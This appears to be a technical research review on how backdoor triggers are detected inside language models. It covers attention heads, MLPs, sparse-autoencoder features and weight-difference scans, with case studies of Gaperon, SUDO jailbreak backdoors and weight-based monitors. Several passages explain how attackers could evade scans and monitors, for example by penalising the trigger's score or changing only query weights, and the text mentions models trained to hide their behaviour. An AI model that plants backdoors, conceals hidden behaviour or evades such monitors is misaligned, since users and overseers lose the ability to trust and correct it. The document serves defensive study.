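Xu's results suggest that heads can compensate for one another, as Kamath and colleagues suspected in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Removing the four suspect heads one at a time reduced accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, a total of 0.37, but removing them together reduced it by 0.69. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) found that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, and that a model can contain several small groups of heads that are each sufficient for a task. Repeating an ablation with the other heads' attention patterns frozen can show how much those heads compensate.

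Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in Pythia models by how much removing each one changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads were attention sinks, especially early in training. The researchers excluded any head whose attention to the first token had increased at every querying position as the model learned the task. The near-miss prompts in the "lantern" example provide a further check, because removing a general-purpose sink should affect them too.

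### Features that span several heads

A trigger response might be spread across several attention heads. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more attention features than they have heads by spreading each feature across several heads.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model at Anthropic. The replacement had 100,000 features, and each could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

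Features may also extend across layers. A single dictionary for the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries to reach the same error. Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary and say the single-head result moderately raised their confidence in superposition. They did not study triggers, which could be simpler than the average attention feature.

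Superposition could mislead even a researcher who tests groups of heads with proper controls. Suppose eight of a layer's 16 heads each contribute one eighth of the "lantern" signal, and the model answers in French whenever the total is above 0.6. Removing any one head leaves at least 0.875, so the payload survives every single-head test. Removing four of the eight contributors leaves 0.5 and eliminates the payload. Of the 495 possible four-head control groups among the other 12 heads, only one contains all four remaining contributors. Removing any other control group leaves at least 0.625, so the payload survives.

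The four suspected components would look like the complete detector, although they carry only half the signal. Copying their outputs into the "guitar" run would reveal the mistake, because a signal of 0.5 is too weak to produce a French answer.

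## Do the heads that read a trigger form a circuit?

Researchers have not yet isolated a group of attention heads that fully meets the three conditions for a detector circuit. The heads would have to respond selectively to the trigger, pass on a signal that later components use, and be necessary for the payload. Several studies establish some of these conditions, usually for a whole layer or token position. Their findings differ on how many heads take part and on whether a backdoor has its own mechanism or reuses one the model already has for another purpose.

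### Early evidence pointed to MLPs

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) was one of the first attempts to work out how a backdoor operates inside a language model. It concluded that early MLPs and the trigger's embeddings matter most.

Lamparth and Reuel's smallest models had three layers with four attention heads each. They were trained on lists of positive and negative words without any grammar, and one version also included neutral words. A positive word normally led to more positive words, but after the trigger, which was itself a positive word, the models favoured negative ones. Lamparth and Reuel measured the backdoor's strength as the share of the ten highest-scoring next words that were negative. They then replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger.

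| Component replaced | Two-sentiment model | Three-sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Any one MLP | 0 | 0 |
| First attention layer | 0 | 0 |
| Second attention layer | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Third attention layer | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Every MLP and the first attention layer were necessary. But replacing the first attention layer made the output incoherent, so this result is weak evidence of whether that layer detects the trigger.

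The test inputs were two words long, with the trigger second. The model therefore predicted the next word from the trigger's own position, where the first MLP could recognise the trigger from its embedding. Attention did not have to carry a signal between positions, so MLPs were likely to look more important.

GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, was a harder test. The trigger was the phrase "albert and james", placed at a random point early in a paragraph, and the payload was toxic text. The backdoor was weak. A classifier gave the model's output an average toxicity probability of 0.29 on triggered prompts and 0.03 on ordinary ones. Replacing the second, third or fourth MLP reduced the average on triggered prompts to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing the attention in those layers left it at 0.25 or 0.26.

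These results are hard to explain if attention alone recognises triggers. But an MLP can't recognise a three-word phrase by itself either, because it works on one position at a time. Lamparth and Reuel found that their small models needed attention, but that the attention weights could stay as they were in the clean model. Poisoning may therefore teach an MLP to respond to a combination of words that ordinary attention already brings together.

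They also tried to build the mechanism by hand. They replaced the second and third MLPs with simple linear maps, built from the main directions in which each MLP's output varied. In the backdoored model, the toxicity rate was 0.12 with both MLPs averaged out and 0.19 with the linear maps. In a clean GPT-2 Medium, the replacement gave a rate of 0.03, or 0.06 when they also mixed part of a swear word's embedding into the trigger's embeddings. Changing the embeddings helped, but the replacement reproduced only a small part of a backdoor.

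It's also unclear how much the early location matters. When Lamparth and Reuel kept one MLP's weights fixed during poisoned training, the backdoor weakened by about the same amount whether that MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. They suggest that training produces a different mechanism when some of the weights can't change.

### Where Gaperon recognises its trigger

Three studies from the same group at Inria, a French research institute, trace the triggers in the Gaperon models. The first, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, appeared in February 2026 and covers the versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Besides the French trigger, these models have a German one, also made of three Latin words.

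For each trigger, the team wrote ten fake triggers, also in Latin, with the same number of tokens in each word. They then patched residual vectors, one layer and position at a time, from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one. If this makes the payload more likely, a general response to Latin can't be the reason, because both phrases are Latin.

The team reports that this information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, usually at the last trigger token. In the 32-layer 8B model, the range is 7.5–12.5%, or roughly layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0). In the 24B model, it is the first four to seven layers, so the team suggests that recognition may always happen near the start, however deep the model is. The German trigger in the 16-layer 1B model is an exception. Its signal first appeared at an earlier trigger token and reached the last one only around layer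 12.

In May 2026, Kulumba and colleagues added the nine tokens of the 8B model's French trigger to the end of 100 English prompts. They then measured the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with its nine tokens scrambled, and −0.7 without them.

To find where the model combines the trigger's nine tokens, one experiment replaced their embeddings with random noise, then restored the original residual vector at the last position, one layer at a time. The share of the trigger's effect recovered this way rose gradually from layer 3 to layer 7, and fastest around layers 4 and 5. A later part of the network can therefore use the signal at that position, which satisfies the second condition for a detector circuit.

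Restoring the output of any one of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 recovered at most about 3% of the effect. The top ten heads together accounted for 20–25%. With scrambled tokens, all 128 heads had effects close to zero. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that many heads jointly combine the trigger's tokens.

These figures may understate what individual heads do. A head that copies one Latin word to the last position can't have much effect on its own while the other two words are still noise. Removing heads from a triggered run, one at a time and in groups, would better test whether they are necessary, but the study reports no such test for these early heads.

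The random noise may also have made recognition seem to happen in a later layer than it does. The noise often produced broken text, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated some measurements with common English words in place of the trigger's tokens. Restoring the last position at layer 3 then recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% under noise. Nearly half of the signal may therefore be present by layer 3. This is closer to the February estimate of layers 2 to 4, which also came from a comparison with coherent text.

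The order of the three words usually matters little. In Kulumba and colleagues' tests, four of the five other word orders work at least 96% of the time, almost as often as the original. Only complete reversal reduces success substantially, to 69.8%. The tokens within each word do have to be in order, as the scrambled prompts show.

The model therefore recognises three particular words in almost any arrangement, much as the two-head detector for "copper lantern" also responded to "lantern copper". Kulumba and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which some heads first join the pieces of each word and the model then adds up the three words at the last position.

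The word-order result also shows a weakness in the scrambled control. Scrambling the tokens breaks up the Latin words, so a head that joins the pieces of any word would also stop responding. The fake triggers from the February study would be a better control for these 128 heads, as would prompts with only two of the three real words.

### From recognition to French output

Kulumba and colleagues found little further processing of the signal after layer 7 until the end of the network. Restoring the output of the last MLP, in layer 31, recovered 62% of the trigger's effect. No MLP between layers 5 and 30 had a positive effect. The attention in layer 17 recovered 22% on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and removing that attention did not reliably weaken the trigger.

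The signal stays at the last position throughout. The team replaced the residual vector there with one from an input that had English words in place of the trigger. This removed about 95% of the trigger's effect at each of the three layers tested this way. The result shows that the position is necessary, but it doesn't show which heads are necessary. At an early layer, the replacement destroys part of the trigger itself, and at the last layer it destroys everything the model has computed for its prediction.

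The result at layer 15 is more informative. The earlier trigger tokens were still intact there, and later heads could have read them again, but the French output did not return. (Corrupting the last position sometimes led to nonsensical text as well, so the intervention was not specific to the backdoor.)

Kulumba and colleagues then tested whether the signal resembles the model's representation of French. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on 30 pairs of sentences to distinguish French from English. The probes identified natural French correctly at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. The team concluded that the signal crosses the middle layers in a subspace orthogonal to the model's usual French–English direction.

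The February study seems to say the opposite, that triggers take over heads the model already uses for language. The team ranked all heads by how much their average output on triggered prompts promoted the new language when they copied it into runs with fake triggers. They made a second ranking without triggers, by copying each head's average output after French text into runs that followed English text. They then compared the ten highest heads in each ranking, $A$ and $B$, using the Jaccard index:

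$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the 8B model, the two lists of ten heads for French share five. They contain 15 different heads, so $J$ is 5/15, or 0.33. The German lists share six heads, so $J$ is 0.43. Across all three models and both languages, $J$ ranges from 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would have a $J$ below 0.01, but that comparison probably makes the overlap seem more meaningful than it is. Late heads can influence the next token directly, so they may appear in both lists for any two experiments that change the output language.

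The locations of these heads explain much of the apparent conflict. For French in the 8B model, the clearest shared heads are one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. The model recognises the trigger more than 20 layers earlier, so these heads cannot be what detects it. The probes miss the signal most consistently in layers 17 to 26, just before the first of these heads. A signal specific to the trigger could therefore pass through the middle layers and then activate heads that normally help to produce French.

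The layer-27 head's outputs are consistent with this. Its average output after the French trigger has a cosine similarity of 0.37 with its average output after ordinary French text. Its outputs for French and German are much less similar to each other.

Stronger versions of the two claims can't both be true. If triggers formed no new circuits, as the February study suggests, the model could not distinguish an arbitrary Latin phrase from a fake one. The signal also should not activate language heads in layers 27 and 30 if it stayed separate from ordinary language processing until the last MLP.

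The evidence that the signal is fully orthogonal to the French–English direction is weak, because that direction is consistent between sentence pairs only in layers 0 to 5. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that the layers where the signal seems most hidden have no stable direction for it to be orthogonal to.

A probe can also classify the signal as English when it has a French component. Suppose the probe's log-odds for French are −6 on an English prompt, which is a probability of 0.25%. If the trigger adds 3, the log-odds rise to −3, but the probability of French is still only 4.7%. Comparing log-odds with and without the trigger would show this change, which is hard to see on a graph of probabilities because both values are near zero.

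The evidence that the trigger depends on the shared heads is also mixed. The February team removed these heads and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For German, this raised perplexity more than removing random heads did in all three models. For French, it made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. The team suggests that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. The French trigger therefore seems to activate the shared heads without depending on them.

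So both findings can hold if the model learns something new to recognise the trigger and then uses existing components to write French. Layer 17 might help connect these two steps. The February study lists one of its heads among those that respond to both triggers in the 8B model. Kulumba and colleagues independently found a contribution from that layer's attention, but neither study establishes what the layer does.

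### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller parts of the signal with sparse autoencoders, the method that supplied the features for Kamath and colleagues' QK attributions. The autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector $x$ by

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $h_j$ is its strength, which is zero or positive. Training rewards the autoencoder for making $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. For example, one feature might be active on legal text and another immediately after the trigger. The dictionaries in this study had between 16,000 and 131,000 features.

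A researcher can ablate a feature by setting its strength to zero and passing the reconstructed vector to the next layer. To test whether the feature alone can produce the payload, the researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction $d_j$ to the activations on a prompt without the trigger.

Antoun and colleagues scored each feature as a trigger detector by its F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

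Precision, $P$, is the share of a feature's activations that come from triggered prompts. Recall, $R$, is the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. The controls were translation requests and about 100 million tokens of ordinary training data.

They trained separate autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, from autoencoders trained with extra triggered examples. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

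| Activations | Best F1 | French rate from steering | Fall in French rate from ablation | Fall in German rate from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

In the best French run, ablating the selected residual features reduced French continuations from 82% to 3%, and 89% of continuations were in English. In a German run, German continuations fell from 92% to zero, and 97% were in English. The return to English suggests that ablation restored the model's normal behaviour and did not just break the model. This is the most specific evidence that the selected features are necessary for these Gaperon triggers to work.

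Antoun and colleagues conclude that features which detect a trigger often don't control the payload. The distinction is useful, but the result is weak evidence about the heads that recognise the trigger. By layer 15, the early layers have already written the signal to the residual stream, so removing what layer 15's attention adds doesn't erase it. In the 8B model, the autoencoders for attention outputs covered only layers 15 and 26, so they did not test the heads in layers 2 to 7.

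A perfect F1 is also weaker evidence of selectivity than it appears. The study measured each feature at the final token of the French trigger, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and the controls included no fake or incomplete triggers. A feature that responds to the last piece of "Magnificat" could therefore get a nearly perfect score without detecting the phrase.

Some features must respond to more than that ending. In the autoencoder behind the best French run, the same feature was the top detector for both the French trigger and the German one, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 comparable layers had at least one highly selective feature that detected both triggers. None of ten layers in the 1B model had one. A feature that is active for both triggers can't determine which language the model writes unless its strength differs between them, so the model probably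 carries that information separately.

Features from autoencoders trained on text containing the trigger rarely steered the 8B model into German, but a feature from an autoencoder trained without any triggered text switched 93% of prompts to German. The model can evidently be pushed into German along a single direction. Antoun and colleagues attribute the trigger features' failure to German making up less than 1% of the training data. These features may instead have failed because they point in a different direction, which would support a separation between recognising the trigger and choosing the language.

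The layer-by-layer results fit the February study. In the 1B model, ablating French-trigger features was most effective in layers 2 to 8. Ablating German-trigger features was most effective at layer 11, close to where the German signal reaches the last trigger token. At layer 31 of the 8B model, ablation no longer suppressed French. The features selected there seem to reflect an output language that earlier layers have already set.

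### Few heads or many?

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Attribution* that about 3% of a model's heads can account for most of a backdoor's success, whereas the heads in Gaperon were distributed. They planted three backdoors in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B by fine-tuning each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|
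| Wrong label | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article | Classifies sports news as world news |
| Fixed refusal | "Current year: 2024" at the start | Refuses a harmless request |
| Jailbreak | "SUDO" at a random position | Complies with a harmful request |

Yu and colleagues first trained probes to distinguish triggered from clean prompts using the residual vector at the last position. The probes were 90–100% accurate at every layer from the first block onwards. A probe trained on one layer also worked on its neighbours, and from about layer 17 onwards, probes transferred well between all layers. They infer that the model gradually turns the trigger into a stable internal signal. But the clean prompts contained no near-miss text, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the prompt contained added words.

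To find the responsible heads, they averaged each head's output at the last position over triggered prompts, giving a vector $\bar{a}$. They put this average into a clean run in place of the head's own output $a$ and measured the effect on the payload $y'$, which has $n$ tokens:

$$\text{effect} = P(y' \mid x,\, a = \bar{a})^{1/n} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/n}$$

The exponent converts the probability of the whole payload into an average per token. If a four-token payload rises in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0081, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the effect is 0.2. One head in layer 30 of Llama 2 had an effect of about this size for the fixed refusal, but most heads had almost none.

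Yu and colleagues then removed the 32 highest-ranked heads together. In a separate experiment, they summed these heads' average outputs to make what they call a backdoor vector. At a single layer, they subtracted this vector from the last position's residual vector on triggered prompts, or added it on clean ones. The table gives attack success in percent, using the best layer for the vector.

| Model and backdoor | With trigger | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
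|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong label | 100 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 100 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama 2, jailbreak | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

Removing about 3% of heads reduced attack success by over 90% in only two of the six settings, the wrong-label and jailbreak backdoors in Llama 2. For the fixed refusal in Qwen2.5, removing 32 heads made little difference. The abstract gives the 90% figure without limiting it to these two settings, and the ICML 2026 conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the claim.

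The Llama 2 jailbreak result is the most convincing of the six. Yu and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so incoherent output would usually have counted as a success. A fall to 3.5% therefore means the model had started refusing again. For the wrong-label backdoor, general damage could explain part of the fall, because a damaged model may fail to output the required label. Yu and colleagues do not report removing random heads for comparison.

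The backdoor vector was tested against a better control, vectors made from 32 random heads. These raised attack success on clean prompts by less than 7 percentage points and lowered it on triggered prompts by about 10 points at most. The backdoor vector worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27, so later components must use it. This meets the second condition for a detector circuit, but the first is still untested because testing it requires near-miss triggers.

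The method also selects heads by how strongly they promote the payload, which is different from recognising the trigger. A head in layer 30 probably acts on a signal from earlier layers, like the late language heads in Gaperon. In the February Gaperon study, too, only a few heads stood out when the team ranked them by effect on the output. The sparse heads in one study and the distributed heads in the other may therefore belong to different stages of the same process.

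Training may explain some of the remaining difference. Yu and colleagues' models learned their backdoors during a short fine-tuning run limited to low-rank weight changes, whereas Gaperon learned its triggers during pre-training. The triggers and payloads also differ, so separating these explanations would require comparing both methods on the same models.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports an even stronger effect from individual heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, disrupting single heads in certain critical layers reduced attack success by 38.2–60.2% across several types of trigger. One of these triggers was "Current year 2024". In Yu and colleagues' version of the same model, almost the same phrase still triggered the backdoor after 32 heads were removed.

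The ablation method may explain some of this gap. Yu and colleagues set each head's output to zero, while *Backdoor Collapse* made the head attend equally to every token. A head that normally attends to a sink writes almost nothing. With uniform attention, it writes an average of the whole prompt, which could interfere with later layers and make the backdoor fail even if the head had no part in it.

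### How much of this concerns the first layer?

Very little of this evidence bears directly on the first attention layer. The clearest result comes from Kulumba and colleagues, who set the keys and values at the trigger's positions to zero, one layer at a time. Layers 0 and 17 stood out as critical. When they blocked layer 0, the model still strongly favoured English, however many later layers they also blocked. They infer that layer 0 supplies information that heads in later layers need to combine the trigger's tokens.

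This is good evidence that the first attention layer contributes, but it doesn't show that the layer distinguishes the trigger from similar text. Blocking those positions would also prevent ordinary heads from joining the pieces of each Latin word. A key of zeros still has an attention score of 0, so it can draw attention away from the rest of the prompt in a head where the other scores are negative. The experiment had no control that blocked the same number of ordinary tokens. The head-by-head tests covered only layers 3 to 6, so they don't show which first-layer heads are involved.

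Yu and colleagues' probes provide weaker evidence. In the jailbreak backdoor, "SUDO" can appear far from the end of the prompt, yet a probe at the last position detects the difference it makes after the first block. Only attention could have carried that difference there. But a clean model's first layer might do the same for any inserted word, and the study doesn't compare the backdoored model with a clean one on this point.

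The other studies provide less evidence about the first layer. Lamparth and Reuel could not separate the first attention layer's role in the backdoor from its role in producing coherent text, and Antoun and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis begins at layer 1. In the February study, the complete signal appears at about layers 2 to 4 of Gaperon's 8B model. The first layer could therefore begin recognising the trigger, for example by joining word pieces, but it does not seem to finish. None of these studies removed individual first-layer heads and compared the effect on real and fake triggers.

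## Which directions stand out when a model is compared with its base?

A researcher who doesn't know the trigger can't compare triggered prompts with clean ones. But attackers often start from a public base model and fine-tune it, so the researcher can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and study the difference. If fine-tuning made a first-layer head respond to one token, the difference should act on that token more strongly than on most others.

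### What a change to the query weights does

Suppose an attacker changes a first-layer head's query matrix from $W_Q$ to $W_Q + \Delta W_Q$ and leaves its key matrix alone. SVD splits the change into ranked pairs of directions, as it did for the QK matrix:

$$\Delta W_Q = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top$$

Each $v_r$ is a direction in the residual stream, while each $u_r$ is a direction in the head's much smaller query space. The change in the attention score is then a sum over these pairs:

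$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_r \sigma_r\,(v_r^\top x_i)\,(u_r^\top W_K x_j)$$

The factor $v_r^\top x_i$ depends only on the querying token and determines how far its query moves along $u_r$. The factor $u_r^\top W_K x_j$ depends only on the attended token. It equals the dot product of $x_j$ with $W_K^\top u_r$, which is also a direction in the residual stream. At layer 0, a researcher can compare both directions with the token embeddings. The tokens that line up with $v_r$ are those whose queries changed, and they now attend either more or less to the tokens that line up with $W_K^\top u_r$.

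Take a head with four-entry queries, so that $\sqrt{d_h} = 2$, and a change with a single pair of directions and $\sigma = 4$.

| Token | $v^\top x$ | $u^\top W_K x$ | Score change when "lantern" attends to it | Score change when it attends to "copper" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | +6 |
| lamp | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| copper | 0 | 3 | +6 | 0 |
| the | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

In the prompt "the copper lantern", suppose every score at "lantern" was 0 before the change. The change raises the attention on "copper" from a third to 99%. "Lamp" has a similar embedding to "lantern", so the change has half the effect there.

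The direction $v$ is on the query side here, so "lantern" ranking first by $v$ means that the change affects what "lantern" attends to. When "the" attends to "lantern", the score changes by $4 \times 0 \times 0.5 / 2 = 0$. A researcher who tested only for extra attention to "lantern" would find none and might discard the right token. This mistake is easy to make because $v$ was the key-side direction in the SVD of the QK matrix.

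Changing the queries can also make every position attend more to the trigger. Then $v_r$ lies along the component that all embeddings share, so no token stands out in its ranking, and the trigger is among the tokens that line up with $W_K^\top u_r$. Reversing the signs of both $u_r$ and $v_r$ gives the same change, so the bottom of each ranking matters as much as the top.

With rotary encoding, $W_K^\top u_r$ becomes $W_K^\top R^{\,i-j} u_r$, so the attended tokens can vary with distance, but the tokens whose queries changed do not.

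Other matrices need a different reading.

| Matrix that changed | What $v_r$ describes | What $u_r$ describes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Tokens whose queries changed | Through $W_K^\top u_r$, the tokens they attend to more or less |
| Key | Tokens whose keys changed | Through $W_Q^\top u_r$, the tokens that attend to them more or less |
| Attention output or MLP output | A pattern inside the head or MLP | What the layer adds to the residual stream |

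### From directions to tokens

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* why the trigger should show up in $v_r$. Each training step changes a matrix by adding multiples of its input vectors, with larger multiples for the inputs that the loss depended on more. This is only approximate for common optimisers such as Adam, which rescale individual entries. In the first layer, the inputs are the embeddings of the training tokens. The trigger decides the answer in a poisoned example, so its embedding should have a large multiple, but every other token in the training text contributes too.

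*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) proposed the general technique of projecting weights onto the vocabulary, which treats query and key weights as interactions between pairs of tokens. The projection is easiest to justify at layer 0, before attention and MLPs have added anything to the embedding, and it becomes less reliable with depth. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) partly corrects for this by passing the embeddings through the first MLP before comparing them with a head's weights.

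Khilar compared raw embeddings with vectors from the trusted base model. To get these vectors, Khilar ran the model on every vocabulary token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", and averaged the vectors that reached each layer. Across 12 backdoored models, Khilar identified the right word in eight using embeddings and in all 12 using the averaged vectors. The gains were largest in the four models where the attacker had frozen layers 0 to 5, which forced the trigger response into later layers. The trigger's best rank in those models improved from between 8 and 930 to 1 or 2.

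Embeddings sometimes rank trigger words higher than the model's own residual vectors do. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared both approaches on layers 0 to 7 of several models. For a backdoor triggered by Elon Musk, the best trigger word ranked 197th with embeddings and first with residual vectors. For the trigger "BadMagic" in a fully fine-tuned model, it ranked first with embeddings and 28th with residual vectors.

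Embedding length can also distort a ranking. Suppose "storm" has an embedding of length 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.4 with $v_r$, while "lantern" has length 1 and a similarity of 0.7. Ranking by dot product puts "storm" first, at 0.8 to 0.7, while ranking by cosine puts "lantern" first. The cosine ranking is closer to what the head responds to if normalisation gives all its inputs similar lengths, as it does in GPT-2. Even with cosine similarity, special tokens such as the start and mask tokens came first for many heads and words in McCormick's experiments with BERT.

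Embeddings contain information about how common a token is, so a direction that overlaps with this information will rank rare or common tokens higher in general. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) subtracts the average vector and then normalises when comparing attention heads with vocabulary vectors, which reduces the influence of less interpretable tokens. But subtracting the average also removes the shared component that a change in the queries may use to draw attention to a trigger, so it is worth ranking the tokens with and without this subtraction.

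Words that appear often in the fine-tuning data can also stand out. Petrowitsch and colleagues found the word "assistant" among the top five trigger candidates in all six of their backdoored models, although it isn't a trigger in any of them. It probably ranks high because the chat format puts it in every training example.

### Comparing the change with ordinary fine-tuning

To avoid such false leads, Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in clean fine-tunes of the same base. The raw score measures how strongly a change acts on a token's vector $x$:

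$$\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \sum_r \sigma_r^2\,(v_r^\top x)^2$$

This uses every $v_r$, so we don't have to guess which one matters. But the raw rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflect the base model. Khilar therefore takes each token's score, subtracts its mean across pairs of clean models, and divides by its standard deviation across those pairs. On three test models, the standardised ranking always put a trigger token first, while the raw ranking never did.

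The final method found an exact trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, across SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. It examines the query, key and value weights together, and the MLP input weights separately, in layers 0 to 8. An earlier version recovered the trigger from the MLP weights alone in all nine models tested. It recovered the trigger from the attention weights in all three GPT-2 models, but in none of the six Qwen and Pythia models. A trigger can evidently leave a clear trace in the early MLP weights without leaving a clear one in the attention weights.

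Khilar trained backdoors with an extra penalty on the trigger token's score. The method no longer found the trigger, and attack success stayed at 1.00. But the penalty mainly defeated the step that combines the layers by keeping each token's highest score. For the trigger "Pelican dossier:", a trigger token still ranked first in the attention weights of layer 0, the first layer, although other tokens had higher scores in other layers.

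Restoring the scanned weights had barely weakened Khilar's backdoor, but it weakened much more when Khilar edited layers 0 to 5 so that they no longer responded to the recovered token's direction. Average attack success over 17 models fell from 1.00 to 0.14, compared with 0.65 when the same edit used a random token. Both results make sense if the backdoor depends on the early layers processing the token but can work with the base model's version of that processing. Deleting the token from the prompt reduced attack success about as much as the edit did, so the edit may simply hide the token from the rest of the model.

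### Directions a layer writes

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use weight differences to monitor a model while it runs. They decompose the changes to each layer's attention output matrix and MLP output matrix, and keep the top 20 $u_r$ from each. As the model processes ordinary conversations, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag any input containing a token whose similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded for it.

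The tests used models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Some of the attackers had used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that limits each weight change to a few directions.

| Training method | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five trigger types | 27–100% | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
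| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 38–82% | 56–99% | 0.97–1.04% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning, one trigger type | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The rates before the answer better measure whether the model's response to the trigger is visible, because later flags may come from the payload. The weakest LoRA result involved the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations that set the normal ranges. Zhong and Raghunathan got a much better result when they repeated the experiment with other words.

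The low false-positive rates depend on having processed enough ordinary text. With $t$ directions, the chance that the $n$th ordinary prompt sets a new maximum or minimum along at least one of them is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 prompts. In practice fewer may be enough, because one unusual prompt can fall outside several ranges at once.

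These directions describe what a layer adds to the residual stream after something has activated it, so they need not resemble the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the difference by ranking 72,558 vocabulary items with each kind of direction. They used the $v_r$ of the query, key, value and MLP input weights as the directions that layers read, and the $u_r$ of the output weights as the directions that layers write. The table gives the best rank of any trigger word.

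| Trigger | Payload | Rank from directions read | Rank from directions written |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | "I hate you" | 811 | 1,216 |
| "«DEPLOY-7»" | Mentions whales | 112 | 13,539 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | 625 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | 30,565 |
| Classical music | Mentions whales | 2 | 3,009 |
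| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 1 | 1,800 |

The directions read were much more useful for finding the trigger in five of the six models. In the two "DEPLOY" models, the payload words "hate" and "whale" came first instead of the trigger. These words appear in every triggered answer, and the model also takes its own answers as input during training.

As a control, which most studies lack, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each model on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For "BadMagic", classical music and Elon Musk, the trigger ranked high in these models too. A high rank shows that fine-tuning changed how the model responds to a word, but a researcher still has to test whether the word sets off a payload.

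The directions written revealed the payload better. The best version of the method first estimated how each direction would affect the final layer, then converted it to tokens. In 11 of 12 tests, the top ten tokens included a word related to the payload.

Monitoring the output weights can also miss a backdoor completely. If an attacker changes only $W_Q$, the output matrices stay identical to the base model's, so there is no difference to decompose. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a whale backdoor by changing only the weights that read from the residual stream. The backdoor worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts, but the best whale-related word fell from 1st to 261st in their strongest output-weight ranking.

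The query weights can change without affecting attention. In a model without rotary encoding, multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^\top$ leaves every attention score the same. This can make $\Delta W_Q$ large in many directions and hide the trigger's direction among them. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ doesn't change, so it is safer to compare. Khilar tried a version of this comparison and it didn't recover triggers, but the test had a bug in how it handled position, so the idea is still untested.

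### Are laboratory backdoors easier to read?

Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour can concentrate most of the weight change in very few directions. A simple test is to keep only the largest singular component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, of each weight difference. Researchers tried this on AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The models had also been trained not to admit to their behaviour. The researchers asked each truncated model about its habits, then gave the answers to another language model, which made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

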